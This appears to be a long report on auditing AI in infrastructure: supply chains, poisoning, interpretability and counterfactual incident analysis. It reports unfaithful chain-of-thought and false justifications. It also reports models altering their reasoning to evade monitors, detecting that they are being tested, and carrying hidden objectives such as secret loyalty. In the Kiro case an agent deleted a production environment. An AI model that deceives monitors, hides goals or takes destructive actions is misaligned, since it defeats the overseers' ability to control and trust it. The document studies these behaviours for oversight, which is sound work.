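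Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. They found that an average of 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates of nonexistent packages ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, about the same as the earlier commercial models. The one open model among them had a rate of 4.8%, far below the earlier open-source average.

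All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' tools. Few of the invented names are dangerous so far, since within six months someone had published a real package under only about 1% of them. But at least 23 names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed, and someone registered another with malware after the test.

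An earlier version of Churilov's paper listed 127 shared names. The revision removed 26 of these because the code was correct but used a module whose name differs from its package's name. The rates count names in generated code, not installations. Nobody has measured how often suppliers of infrastructure software install a package that an AI made up.

### Poisoned data and models

The faults described so far are in code that someone can read, but a fault can also enter through the material used to build an AI model. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate an AI system, including its data, the people who label that data, the model's weights (its internal numbers), cloud services and updates. Many organisations may contribute to that chain, and the utility that uses the system may have a contract with only one of them.

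Suppose an attacker adds altered examples to a public collection of equipment readings. A developer trains a fault-detection model on the collection, a vendor adapts the model to pumps, and several utilities buy the result. The altered examples may cause the model to miss a particular vibration pattern but perform normally otherwise. The vendor will not find the problem unless its tests include that pattern. Careless labelling of the original readings could have a similar effect.

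A poisoned model is harder to investigate than a bad library. An investigator can use the water-level library's public history to find the exact lines that repeat old readings and the name of whoever submitted them. A model's weights contain no such lines, because training spreads each example's influence across a very large number of values. The investigator would need the training data, which the vendor may never have had.

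Thapa and colleagues describe a control-room attack in which someone tampers with the documents that an assistant looks up. Investigators can reconstruct this kind of tampering more easily if the operator keeps a dated copy of every document. Otherwise, someone may correct the altered page before anyone investigates, without realising that it has already influenced a decision.

### What component lists and build records can prove

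Engineers have developed several kinds of record to make supply chains easier to check. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product, usually with their versions and suppliers. If the vendor of the pump software had provided one, the utility could have seen that the software contained version 2.4 of the water-level library. Once somebody reported the fault, every other customer with an SBOM could have checked it for the same version. SBOMs therefore help most in finding out whether a fault could recur elsewhere. They also help establish what happened by showing which version was running, but only if the vendor updates the list with every release and includes the libraries that the product's libraries depend on.

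An AI bill of materials adds models and data to the list. Thapa and colleagues recommend using one to make an AI system's dependencies visible. For the control-room assistant described earlier, it could show that two neighbouring grid operators had bought different products built on the same language model. It would help little in the water tank example. The pump software contains no model, and the coding assistant that wrote the faulty lines never became part of the product, so an accurate and complete AI bill of materials for that software could be empty.

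A signed build record documents the step between source code and finished product. The best-known framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). The service that builds the product signs a statement that lists the source code it used, how it built the file, and the file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A customer can recalculate the hash, and if it doesn't match, the file is not the one the service built. At SLSA's higher levels, the build service must also make it hard for the vendor's own developers to forge the statement. The record helps show what happened during the build and whether the vendor followed its build standard, but it provides no evidence that the source code was good.

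A customer who relies on a signed record still has to trust the build service. Reproducible builds reduce that dependence by letting a second party compile the same source code with the same tools and settings and check that the resulting file is identical. Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of day, and the second party needs the source code, which vendors of control software often keep secret. Large AI models are harder to reproduce because training involves random choices, is expensive and can give slightly different results on different hardware. A customer can seldom confirm that a model was produced from the stated data, although they can check that its file has not changed since release.

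The water-level library could pass all of these checks, with a correct SBOM entry, a valid signature and a reproducible build, and the tank would still overflow. Security tools that read SBOMs compare the components with databases of known vulnerabilities, so they would have missed this fault during the eleven months when nobody knew about it. An SBOM would also list a malicious package with an AI-invented name, or a poisoned model, under its correct name.

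Whether a component is sound also depends on its use. Repeating the last reading is reasonable for a chart on a public website, where a short gap would only look untidy, but in a pump controller it hides a failed sensor. To judge whether the vendor met a proper standard, an auditor would need a written requirement that the software raise an alarm when readings stop. The auditor would also need the result of a test, run on the exact version the utility installed, in which the sensor stayed unplugged for much longer than two seconds. SemaPLC keeps test records of roughly this kind for PLC code, but a bill of materials doesn't normally include them.

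None of these records can show whether the tank would have overflowed without the AI. The contributor might have written the same lines unaided or copied them from an old forum post.

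## Why can an auditor not read the reasons for a decision from the model?

Even with complete records of the storm, an auditor would struggle to find out why the control-room assistant recommended closing the breaker. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for a person to understand or if it is proprietary. The two conditions often occur together but need different remedies. A contract or court order can give an auditor access to a proprietary model, but it will not make a complicated model understandable.

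### Why there is no rule to look up

A language model has no equivalent of the relay's 600-ampere setting because it is a neural network, which turns numbers representing the input into numbers representing the output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its developers start with random weights, run an example through the network, measure the error in the output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

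The finished model may behave as if it followed a rule such as "move the load when a line is out", but no single weight contains that rule. Many weights together produce the behaviour, and the same weights also help produce text about cookery or contract law. An auditor with all the weights could repeat the calculation, but it would consist of billions of arithmetic steps, none of which refers to a breaker or a limit.

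A network that monitors a few dozen pump sensors is far smaller, but it has no readable rule either. According to *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025), when a model raises an alert that nobody can explain, a plant operator has to either ignore a warning that may be critical or order a costly emergency shutdown on trust.

Engineers therefore use substitutes for a readable rule. They estimate how much each input contributed to the output, read the explanation a language model writes, or look for recognisable patterns in the model's internal activity.

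### Dividing the credit between two sensors

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. One popular method uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory designed to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model calculates a risk score for a power transformer from two temperature sensors, A and B, in the same tank of oil. Sensor B is a spare, and the two readings almost always match. In training, the model learned to use only sensor A, and its score is A's reading in °C minus 50. On an ordinary day both sensors read 60°C and the score is 10. Tonight both read 90°C and the score is 40.

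Let v(S) be the score when only the readings in the set S are known. The Shapley value averages what sensor A adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

credit to A = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

The formula for B's credit is the same with the letters swapped. But the model cannot run with a reading missing, so the analyst has to choose a value, called the baseline, to stand in for it.

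| Baseline for a missing reading | v(neither) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day, 60°C | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| A hot afternoon, 85°C | 35 | 40 | 35 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| The other sensor's reading, or 60°C if both are missing | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 15 |

With the last baseline, sensor B gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. If B reads 90°C, A probably does too, so knowing B is enough to predict the score. Giving B credit makes sense if the goal is to find which readings carry information about the score, but it is misleading about which readings the model used. An investigator who replaced sensor B because of it would not change the score.

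The arithmetic in all three rows is correct, so an attribution report that leaves out its baseline is almost impossible to judge. The misleading row is easy to spot in this example because the formula is known, but an auditor who needs attribution has no such formula to check against. The problem is common because control systems contain many groups of sensors that rise and fall together.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that methods which only vary a model's inputs and observe its outputs are often misleading and can fail to identify what caused a decision. A company could also use these methods to make a harmful decision look innocent.

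### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can easily read this text, but it explains the answer only if it mentions what influenced that answer.

Researchers plant hints in questions to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives the example of a model asked which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly answered "Mississippian", but switched to "Hohokam" when the researchers added that a Stanford professor thought that was the answer. One version of its reasoning mentioned deferring to the professor. Another left the professor out and asserted that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders, which reads like an ordinary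 explanation.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where its answer switched, compared with 7% for an otherwise similar model without that training. But when the hint was only a user replying "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model's reasoning gave that as the cause of the switch.

Anthropic researchers ran a similar test with six kinds of hint in April 2025. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, and the models often gave false justifications for those answers.

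Newer results vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the six kinds of hint to 12 models with public weights, and the text acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also depends on the scoring method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

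Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. A grid operator that logs only the text shown on the control-room screen may therefore lose most of the useful evidence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't make an explanation false. A short text has to compress a very large calculation, so it will always omit something. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hint more often when they were allowed to produce more text, with the rate reaching 90% in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all such reasoning is faithful.

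The objection is a good defence of the models, but it is less help to an auditor. Suppose a shift supervisor typed "I'd close the breaker" into the assistant and this influenced its advice, but its reasoning discussed only line loads. Every statement about the loads could be true, and the auditor would still not learn that the remark had tipped the advice. The hint tests are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time.

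The evidence became less encouraging during 2026. In March, OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that models had trouble controlling what appeared in their chains of thought. It considered this good news because a model that cannot control its written reasoning cannot easily use it to mislead.

The *Technical primer* (2026) by the British government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The primer lists critical national infrastructure among the high-stakes settings where monitorability matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

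Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in tests with reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions to alter its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, an instruction that a control-room assistant would not normally receive. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The results therefore don't show how often explanations are misleading in ordinary use, but auditors can no longer trust the explanations on the grounds that models can hardly control them. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain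 of thought.

Monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning is also expected to become harder. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what they write. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability, but together they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor this way. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from their institute's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

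More text can even make checking less accurate. In one British simulation, a second AI model missed 19% of Astra's violations when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that the published account does not give the number of cases or explain the result, and that in other tests the reasoning helped to reveal problems. An auditor of the control-room assistant would do well to form a view from the alarms and the recommendation before reading the rationale.

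### What researchers can find inside a model

Interpretability researchers look for meaning in activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a concept from those numbers.

To use a probe on the control-room assistant, researchers would record its activations in many situations where a switching action would exceed a relay's setting and many where it wouldn't, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They could then apply it to the activations from the storm. If the probe detected an exceeded setting, that would suggest the model contained the information, though the assistant might not have used it. To find out whether it did, the researchers could alter the relevant activations and see whether the advice changed. If the probe detected nothing, the information might be missing or stored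 in a form the probe couldn't recognise.

Probes can reveal things that the written reasoning omits. In 6.5% of cases, Anthropic used internal methods to find signs that its model Mythos Preview had registered it was being tested, while the model's text mentioned this in only 0.8%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites this result as a reason to give outside testers more access. Apollo tests models for their developers, so it has an interest in the recommendation. The gap still matters for any audit that treats good behaviour in a test as evidence of good behaviour in service.

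A larger experiment found only modest benefits from looking inside the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which doesn't look inside the model. That tool uses another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

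Tools that looked inside the models raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group that was relatively easy to audit. They made almost no difference on another group, and one technique, which adjusted activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful clues that the investigator ignored or couldn't separate from noise, so a skilled person might have done better with them. But Sheshadri and colleagues were looking for tendencies that the models showed repeatedly. An accident investigator usually needs the cause of a single recommendation, which may not reflect any lasting tendency.

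Interpretability can therefore support a specific claim, such as that the assistant had registered the relay's setting, and sometimes that this affected its advice. It cannot yet fully explain a large model's decision or rule out every other influence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews, concludes more broadly that present oversight techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, and that newer methods are not mature enough to replace them. The experts disagreed about whether developers will switch to models that reason entirely in internal numbers. If they do, auditors will have no written reasoning to read and will depend much more on these immature methods.

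### What the supplier lets an auditor see

An auditor needs access to the model to use even the tools that work. If the assistant's vendor rents the underlying model from an AI company and reaches it over the internet, the vendor never receives the weights and so cannot give them to the auditor. The AI company has no contract with the grid operator and may regard the weights and training data as trade secrets.

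Secrecy can prevent an auditor from reading the reasons for a decision even when the model is much simpler. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*. Because the model was secret, the public could not have checked its calculations even if they had been easy to follow.

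Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The table applies them to the assistant.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Possible use after the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Give the assistant similar alarms with and without the relay's setting |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | See how close the assistant came to giving different advice |
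| White-box | Weights and activations, with the ability to alter and retrain the model | Probe for the relay's setting and test whether it mattered |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, source code and the developer's own test results | Find out whether anyone tested the assistant on load transfers |

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit, mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to test. A hundred alarms that can each be on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations, even before counting the orders in which they could arrive. Queries can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none exists, and a developer who knows the questions in advance can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box access also prevents an auditor from examining components separately. If the vendor's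 software had dropped an alarm before it reached the language model, the auditor would see only bad advice and might blame the wrong company.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which lets auditors query a system from outside, should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves and because auditors can easily repeat their queries. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not sufficient, since the paper calls it only a minimum. Auditors can use queries to show that an assistant gives bad advice in a certain situation, but queries are much less useful for showing why.

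In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how access affects an audit. They trained a model to do whatever it had learned automated graders would reward, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them about this objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Only one team worked without the weights and data, which is a very small sample, and since the successful teams had both, the result doesn't show which an auditor needs more.

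Some experiments are impossible from outside. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of a model called o3 partway through its tests, removing passages in which the model speculated about being tested. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A tester who could not edit the reasoning could have measured only the lower rate.

Developers mostly grant this access voluntarily, and they may set conditions even for a government body. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the British institute to use only OpenAI's own models to process Astra's full reasoning. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, according to the same report.

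Developers reasonably worry that wider access could leak valuable or dangerous models. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. A developer could let auditors run tests on the weights remotely without being able to copy them, or host auditors at a secure site, as nuclear plants host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors could cover the remaining risk. Such measures protect secrets well enough in other industries that secrecy alone is a weak reason to refuse an audit, although the remote tools still need development. Cost and developers' willingness to cooperate are harder problems, since a small water utility has little power to demand a site visit from a large AI company.

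### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that where mistakes could do serious harm, developers should build models that people can understand from the start. She warns that trying to explain black boxes afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. The transformer example shows the appeal of her view. If the manual defines the score as sensor A's temperature minus 50, an auditor can explain the score without calculating Shapley values or debating baselines.

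*The Secrets of Machine Learning* disputes the usual claim that readable models are less accurate. It argues that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and that most developers never try to build a readable alternative. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) offers some support from industrial control. It describes a fault detector that groups normal sensor readings by what the pumps and valves are doing, and flags readings that don't fit. On three public industrial datasets, the detector found problems about as well as representative conventional methods.

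That test covered one kind of task and used recorded data, so it doesn't settle the question for demand forecasts or a live plant. The detector also uses language models to turn its statistics and rules into explanations for operators. Some of the doubt about generated text therefore applies here too, but an engineer can check the explanations against the rules and the readings.

The objection about text is harder to answer. A short list of rules is not enough to interpret a switching procedure or a technician's handwritten note. A partial solution is to have a language model translate a question into a small computer program, which ordinary software then runs. An auditor can read the program and reproduce the result. Young notes that this makes the reasoning verifiable by construction but doesn't extend to open-ended problems that are hard to translate into a program. Because the opaque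 model writes the program, someone also has to check that it matches the question.

Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for models that work on sensor readings, including many of those closest to physical equipment, and weakest for assistants that work on documents. An operator could require a readable model for transformer alarms and still use a language model to search procedures in the same control room, provided that the search tool cannot start recommending switching actions without anyone noticing.

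### Human operators are opaque too

An auditor cannot read the reasons for a decision from a human operator's brain, and people often give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they did something. It would be unfair to reject an AI system for failing a test that human operators would also fail.

A careful investigator checks the operator's account against the alarms on her screen, the procedure she was following and the length of her shift, even when the account sounds reasonable. An auditor should check the assistant's rationale against other evidence in the same way.

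The comparison between an AI assistant and a human operator is weaker once an auditor starts asking questions. Investigators know from long experience how people go wrong when they are tired, rushed or looking at a confusing display, so they can judge whether an operator's account fits. They have much less experience of how language models go wrong, and a model can write fluently about a power line while making an error that no trained operator would make. The operator also remembers something of the decision, whereas an assistant asked about it a week later generates new text from whatever records the auditor supplies.

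The assistant is easier to examine than the operator in one respect. If the supplier has kept the right version and gives an auditor access to it, the auditor can run it on the same alarms a thousand times, changing one alarm each time. The operator can't be retested this way because they already know how the storm ended.

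## After an incident, can anyone tell whether AI changed the decision?

In the invented storm, the operator closed the breaker after the assistant recommended it. To find out whether the recommendation mattered, an auditor has to ask the counterfactual question of whether she would have closed the breaker without it. If so, the AI did not change the decision, however poor its advice was.

The storm happened only once, with the recommendation on the screen. Better logging cannot show what the operator would have done without it, because that never happened. An engineer could use the relay's rule to work out what it would have done with a different input, but the operator has no such rule.

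The auditor also has to decide what "without the AI" means. It could mean the same screen with the recommendation left blank, or a control room with a second operator on shift instead of the assistant. These comparisons may give different answers. If the operator would have closed the same breaker four minutes later, after checking the relay's setting, asking only whether she would have closed it would miss the assistant's influence. It is safer to set the action, the time limit and the comparison before looking at the evidence.

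### Rerunning the assistant

An auditor can recover some of the missing information by giving the same assistant the same inputs again, which is called a replay. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what investigators need to reconstruct an incident. The table applies the idea to the storm.

| What the replay needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
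| Exact model version | A newer version may give different advice |
| Settings, including the temperature and random seed | The assistant may choose its words more or less randomly than it did that evening |
| Full prompt, including the vendor's hidden instructions | The auditor tests a different task |
| Retrieved documents | Someone may have corrected the switching procedure since |
| Tool results | A query to the relay database returns today's setting |
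| Alarms and sensor readings, in order of arrival | The assistant receives a tidier picture than it had during the storm |
| The operator's screen | The auditor may study advice that she saw only in shortened form |

The settings matter because a language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random. The temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words, and the seed is the number that starts the sequence of random picks. The same seed and inputs should in principle produce the same text, but a cloud service may process a request alongside other customers' requests, which can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the last digits of the result. If two words are almost equally likely, that small change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

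Auditors can account for randomness by running the replay many times, but the results may still be ambiguous. Suppose only 2 replays in 100 recommend closing the breaker. That count alone doesn't show whether the advice that evening was an unlucky draw or the replay lacks something that nobody recorded, such as an alarm that arrived twice.

A replay is impossible if the supplier has retired the model and kept no copy. Using its successor is risky because a better model may avoid the mistake and make the original advice look sounder than it was. A grid operator that rents the model therefore needs a contract requiring the supplier to keep old versions available. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the same model version and computing environment as in the incident.

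Even a perfect replay reproduces only the assistant's half of the decision, and not what the operator would have done without the advice.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

A company can run an experiment to measure how much an AI assistant's recommendations change its operators' decisions. Suppose software hides a random half of the assistant's recommendations to close a breaker. If operators close the breaker in 30% of cases when the recommendation is hidden and 75% when it is shown (these figures are invented), then showing the recommendation raises the rate by 45 percentage points on average.

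An auditor, however, wants to know what share of the closures that followed a recommendation would not have happened without it. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls this the probability of necessity. The experiment does not determine it exactly, because different mixtures of alarms can produce the same two percentages. The table shows the two extremes for every 100 alarms.

| What the operator would do | If the recommendation never deters anyone | If it deters as many as possible |
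|---|---|---|
| Close the breaker either way | 30 | 5 |
| Close it only if the recommendation is shown | 45 | 70 |
| Close it only if the recommendation is hidden | 0 | 25 |
| Leave it open either way | 25 | 0 |
| **Share of closures with the recommendation shown that depended on it** | **45 of 75 = 60%** | **70 of 75 = 93%** |

In both columns, operators close the breaker 75 times with the recommendation and 30 times without it. The third row is possible because a recommendation can discourage people from following it. An operator who distrusts the assistant might check the relay's setting because the assistant suggested closing the breaker, and then decide against it.

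If s is the rate when the recommendation is shown and h the rate when it is hidden, the general formula is

(s − h) / s ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(s, 1 − h) / s

provided that s is at least as large as h. With s = 0.75 and h = 0.30, the limits are 0.45 / 0.75 = 60% and 0.70 / 0.75 = about 93%. Tian and Pearl show that these limits are as tight as the data allow without further assumptions. If the company can justify assuming that a recommendation never deters anyone, the answer is exactly 60%.

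The calculation also depends on how the company ran the experiment. It must have hidden recommendations at random, because operators who could choose might look at them only when unsure. Operators must also behave normally when the recommendation is missing. An operator who has used the assistant for a year may have lost the habit of working without it, so the 30% would reflect how she works now, not how she worked before the company bought it. The experiment needs enough alarms, too. With only 40 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 45-point effect would run from about 25 to 65 points.

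The experiment is also hard to run safely, because withholding good advice during a real emergency could cause the harm the company wants to prevent. A simulator avoids that risk, but people may act differently when they know no town can lose power.

### From a group of alarms to one alarm

For a closure picked at random from the experiment, the 60% makes it reasonable to conclude that the assistant probably changed the decision. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a more than doubled risk as enough to hold someone responsible, and here the rate rises by a factor of 2.5. But an auditor investigates a particular closure because something unusual happened, so the 60% may not apply to the closure during the storm.

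Suppose half of the alarms in the experiment were routine and half came during storms. In routine alarms, the recommendation raised the closure rate from 5% to 85%. In storms, where operators often closed the breaker anyway, it raised the rate only from 55% to 65%. The averages are still 30% and 75%, but the limits are very different:

| Alarms | Hidden | Shown | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
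| Routine | 5% | 85% | 94% to 100% |
| Storm | 55% | 65% | 15% to 69% |
| All, without separating them | 30% | 75% | 60% to 93% |

For a storm alarm, the auditor can no longer say that the recommendation probably made the difference. Separating the alarms also narrows the range for the whole group to between 60% and about 87%. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits in this way from recorded circumstances, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives them from partial knowledge of what causes what. Both methods need data about the conditions of each alarm, which the company has to collect at the time.

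Records of ordinary use can also change the answer. In an invented example by Tian and Pearl, 16 of every 1,000 patients die in a trial when given a drug and 14 when not. Those figures alone suggest the drug caused at least one in eight of the deaths among patients who took it. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and deaths among the other half already equal the number expected if no one took it. So all the patients who chose the drug and died would have survived without it. The same problem arises if operators can choose whether to open the assistant, because an experiment that makes the choice for them covers a different mix of alarms from normal service.

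Even a large amount of this data can't show whether the recommendation changed a particular decision. If 60% of closures depended on the recommendation, the experiment doesn't reveal whether the storm closure was one of them. The auditor needs evidence from that evening. If the log shows that the operator selected the breaker before the recommendation reached her screen, she was probably going to close it anyway. If it shows that she had started preparing a different switching plan and abandoned it eight seconds after the recommendation appeared, the assistant probably changed her mind.

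### The Kiro dispute

Amazon and the Financial Times publicly disagreed over this kind of question after a minor interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to examine their cloud bills. The two accounts agree on more than their headlines suggest.

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, cites four people familiar with the matter who described a 13-hour interruption. They said it began after engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent that can run commands, make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval,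 which AWS would normally have required.

The next day, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment.

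The two sides also disagree about whether there was another outage. Employees described an earlier one involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool. Amazon told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier fault was in an internal system, but outsiders have no records to check this against.

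After the December interruption, AWS required peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use) and trained its staff. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding these safeguards afterwards fits poorly with the explanation that user error was the cause. The safeguards are weak evidence against Amazon, because peer review is also a sensible response to an engineer having too much access.

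If the Financial Times' sources are right, the interruption happened because Kiro chose to delete the environment, the engineer's permissions allowed it, and nobody else had to approve the change. If any one of these had not been true, the service would probably have stayed up. "AI error" describes the choice and "access-control error" describes the permissions, so both can be accurate descriptions of the same event. In their method for analysing incidents, Ezell and colleagues also treat excessive access to tools and an agent's poor choice of action as separate kinds of cause.

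Amazon said that any tool could have caused the interruption, but that doesn't show whether it would have happened without Kiro. Gizmodo similarly objected that a person could have made the same mistake but did not. An auditor would ask whether the engineer would have deleted the environment if doing the job by hand with the same permissions. Neither published account includes the answer. AWS wrote an internal review of the outage but has not published it.

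Public databases of AI incidents cannot resolve the dispute either. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry written by AI from press reports, attributes the outage to a malfunction of Kiro and calls its changes "unauthorized". But the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and Amazon said the permissions were too broad. The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm from the use of AI as well as from malfunctions, so an entry in its database doesn't establish that the AI malfunctioned. People can also blame AI with much less evidence. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that the US Homeland Security secretary, citing an unnamed technology contact, blamed AI for outages in November 2026. Microsoft and the FAA found no AI cause, according to IBTimes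 UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

A similar disagreement followed several outages on Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. Amazon acknowledged that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but it called the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let a user error have too wide an effect. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon said none of the outages involved AI-written code, but that doesn't rule out AI influence, since the engineer had acted on AI advice.

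### What to record

These disputes suggest that a company should log each command an agent runs, the permissions in force, any approval and the identity under which the command ran. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that investigators need the identity to tell whether a company managed its accounts badly or an agent got around the access controls. If Kiro ran its commands under the engineer's name, a log that recorded only the name would show the engineer deleting the environment.

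For an assistant that gives advice, the log should contain everything in the replay table, what the assistant looked up, when the recommendation appeared, and when the operator acted. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by a developer on the Kiro team, describes an agent that investigates alarms at night. In one case, the agent ruled out competing explanations and produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call typed a single sentence in reply. Of the agent's actions, 96.9% only read information, so a log of changes to the system would omit nearly all the work that shaped the engineer's choice.

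Some of these records belong to other companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that the company deploying an agent and the provider of a tool it uses can both keep logs, and that these logs reveal different things. In the storm, the vendor's log might show that the assistant requested the relay's setting, while the relay database's log shows that the request never arrived. To combine the logs, the auditor needs matching clocks and an identifier that links entries across them.

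Storing text is fairly cheap. If a control room handled 1,000 alarms an hour and kept 100 kilobytes of text for each, it would collect about 880 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Screen recordings and rapid sensor readings take much more space, so a company might keep them in full only around disturbances.

Privacy and security are harder to deal with. A detailed log records how long each operator hesitated and what they typed, and staff may reasonably fear that managers will use it to discipline them. The log also describes the grid's weak points, which would interest an attacker. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the complete log for investigators who ask for it. The company could also limit who can open the full log and store a copy where the staff under investigation cannot edit it.

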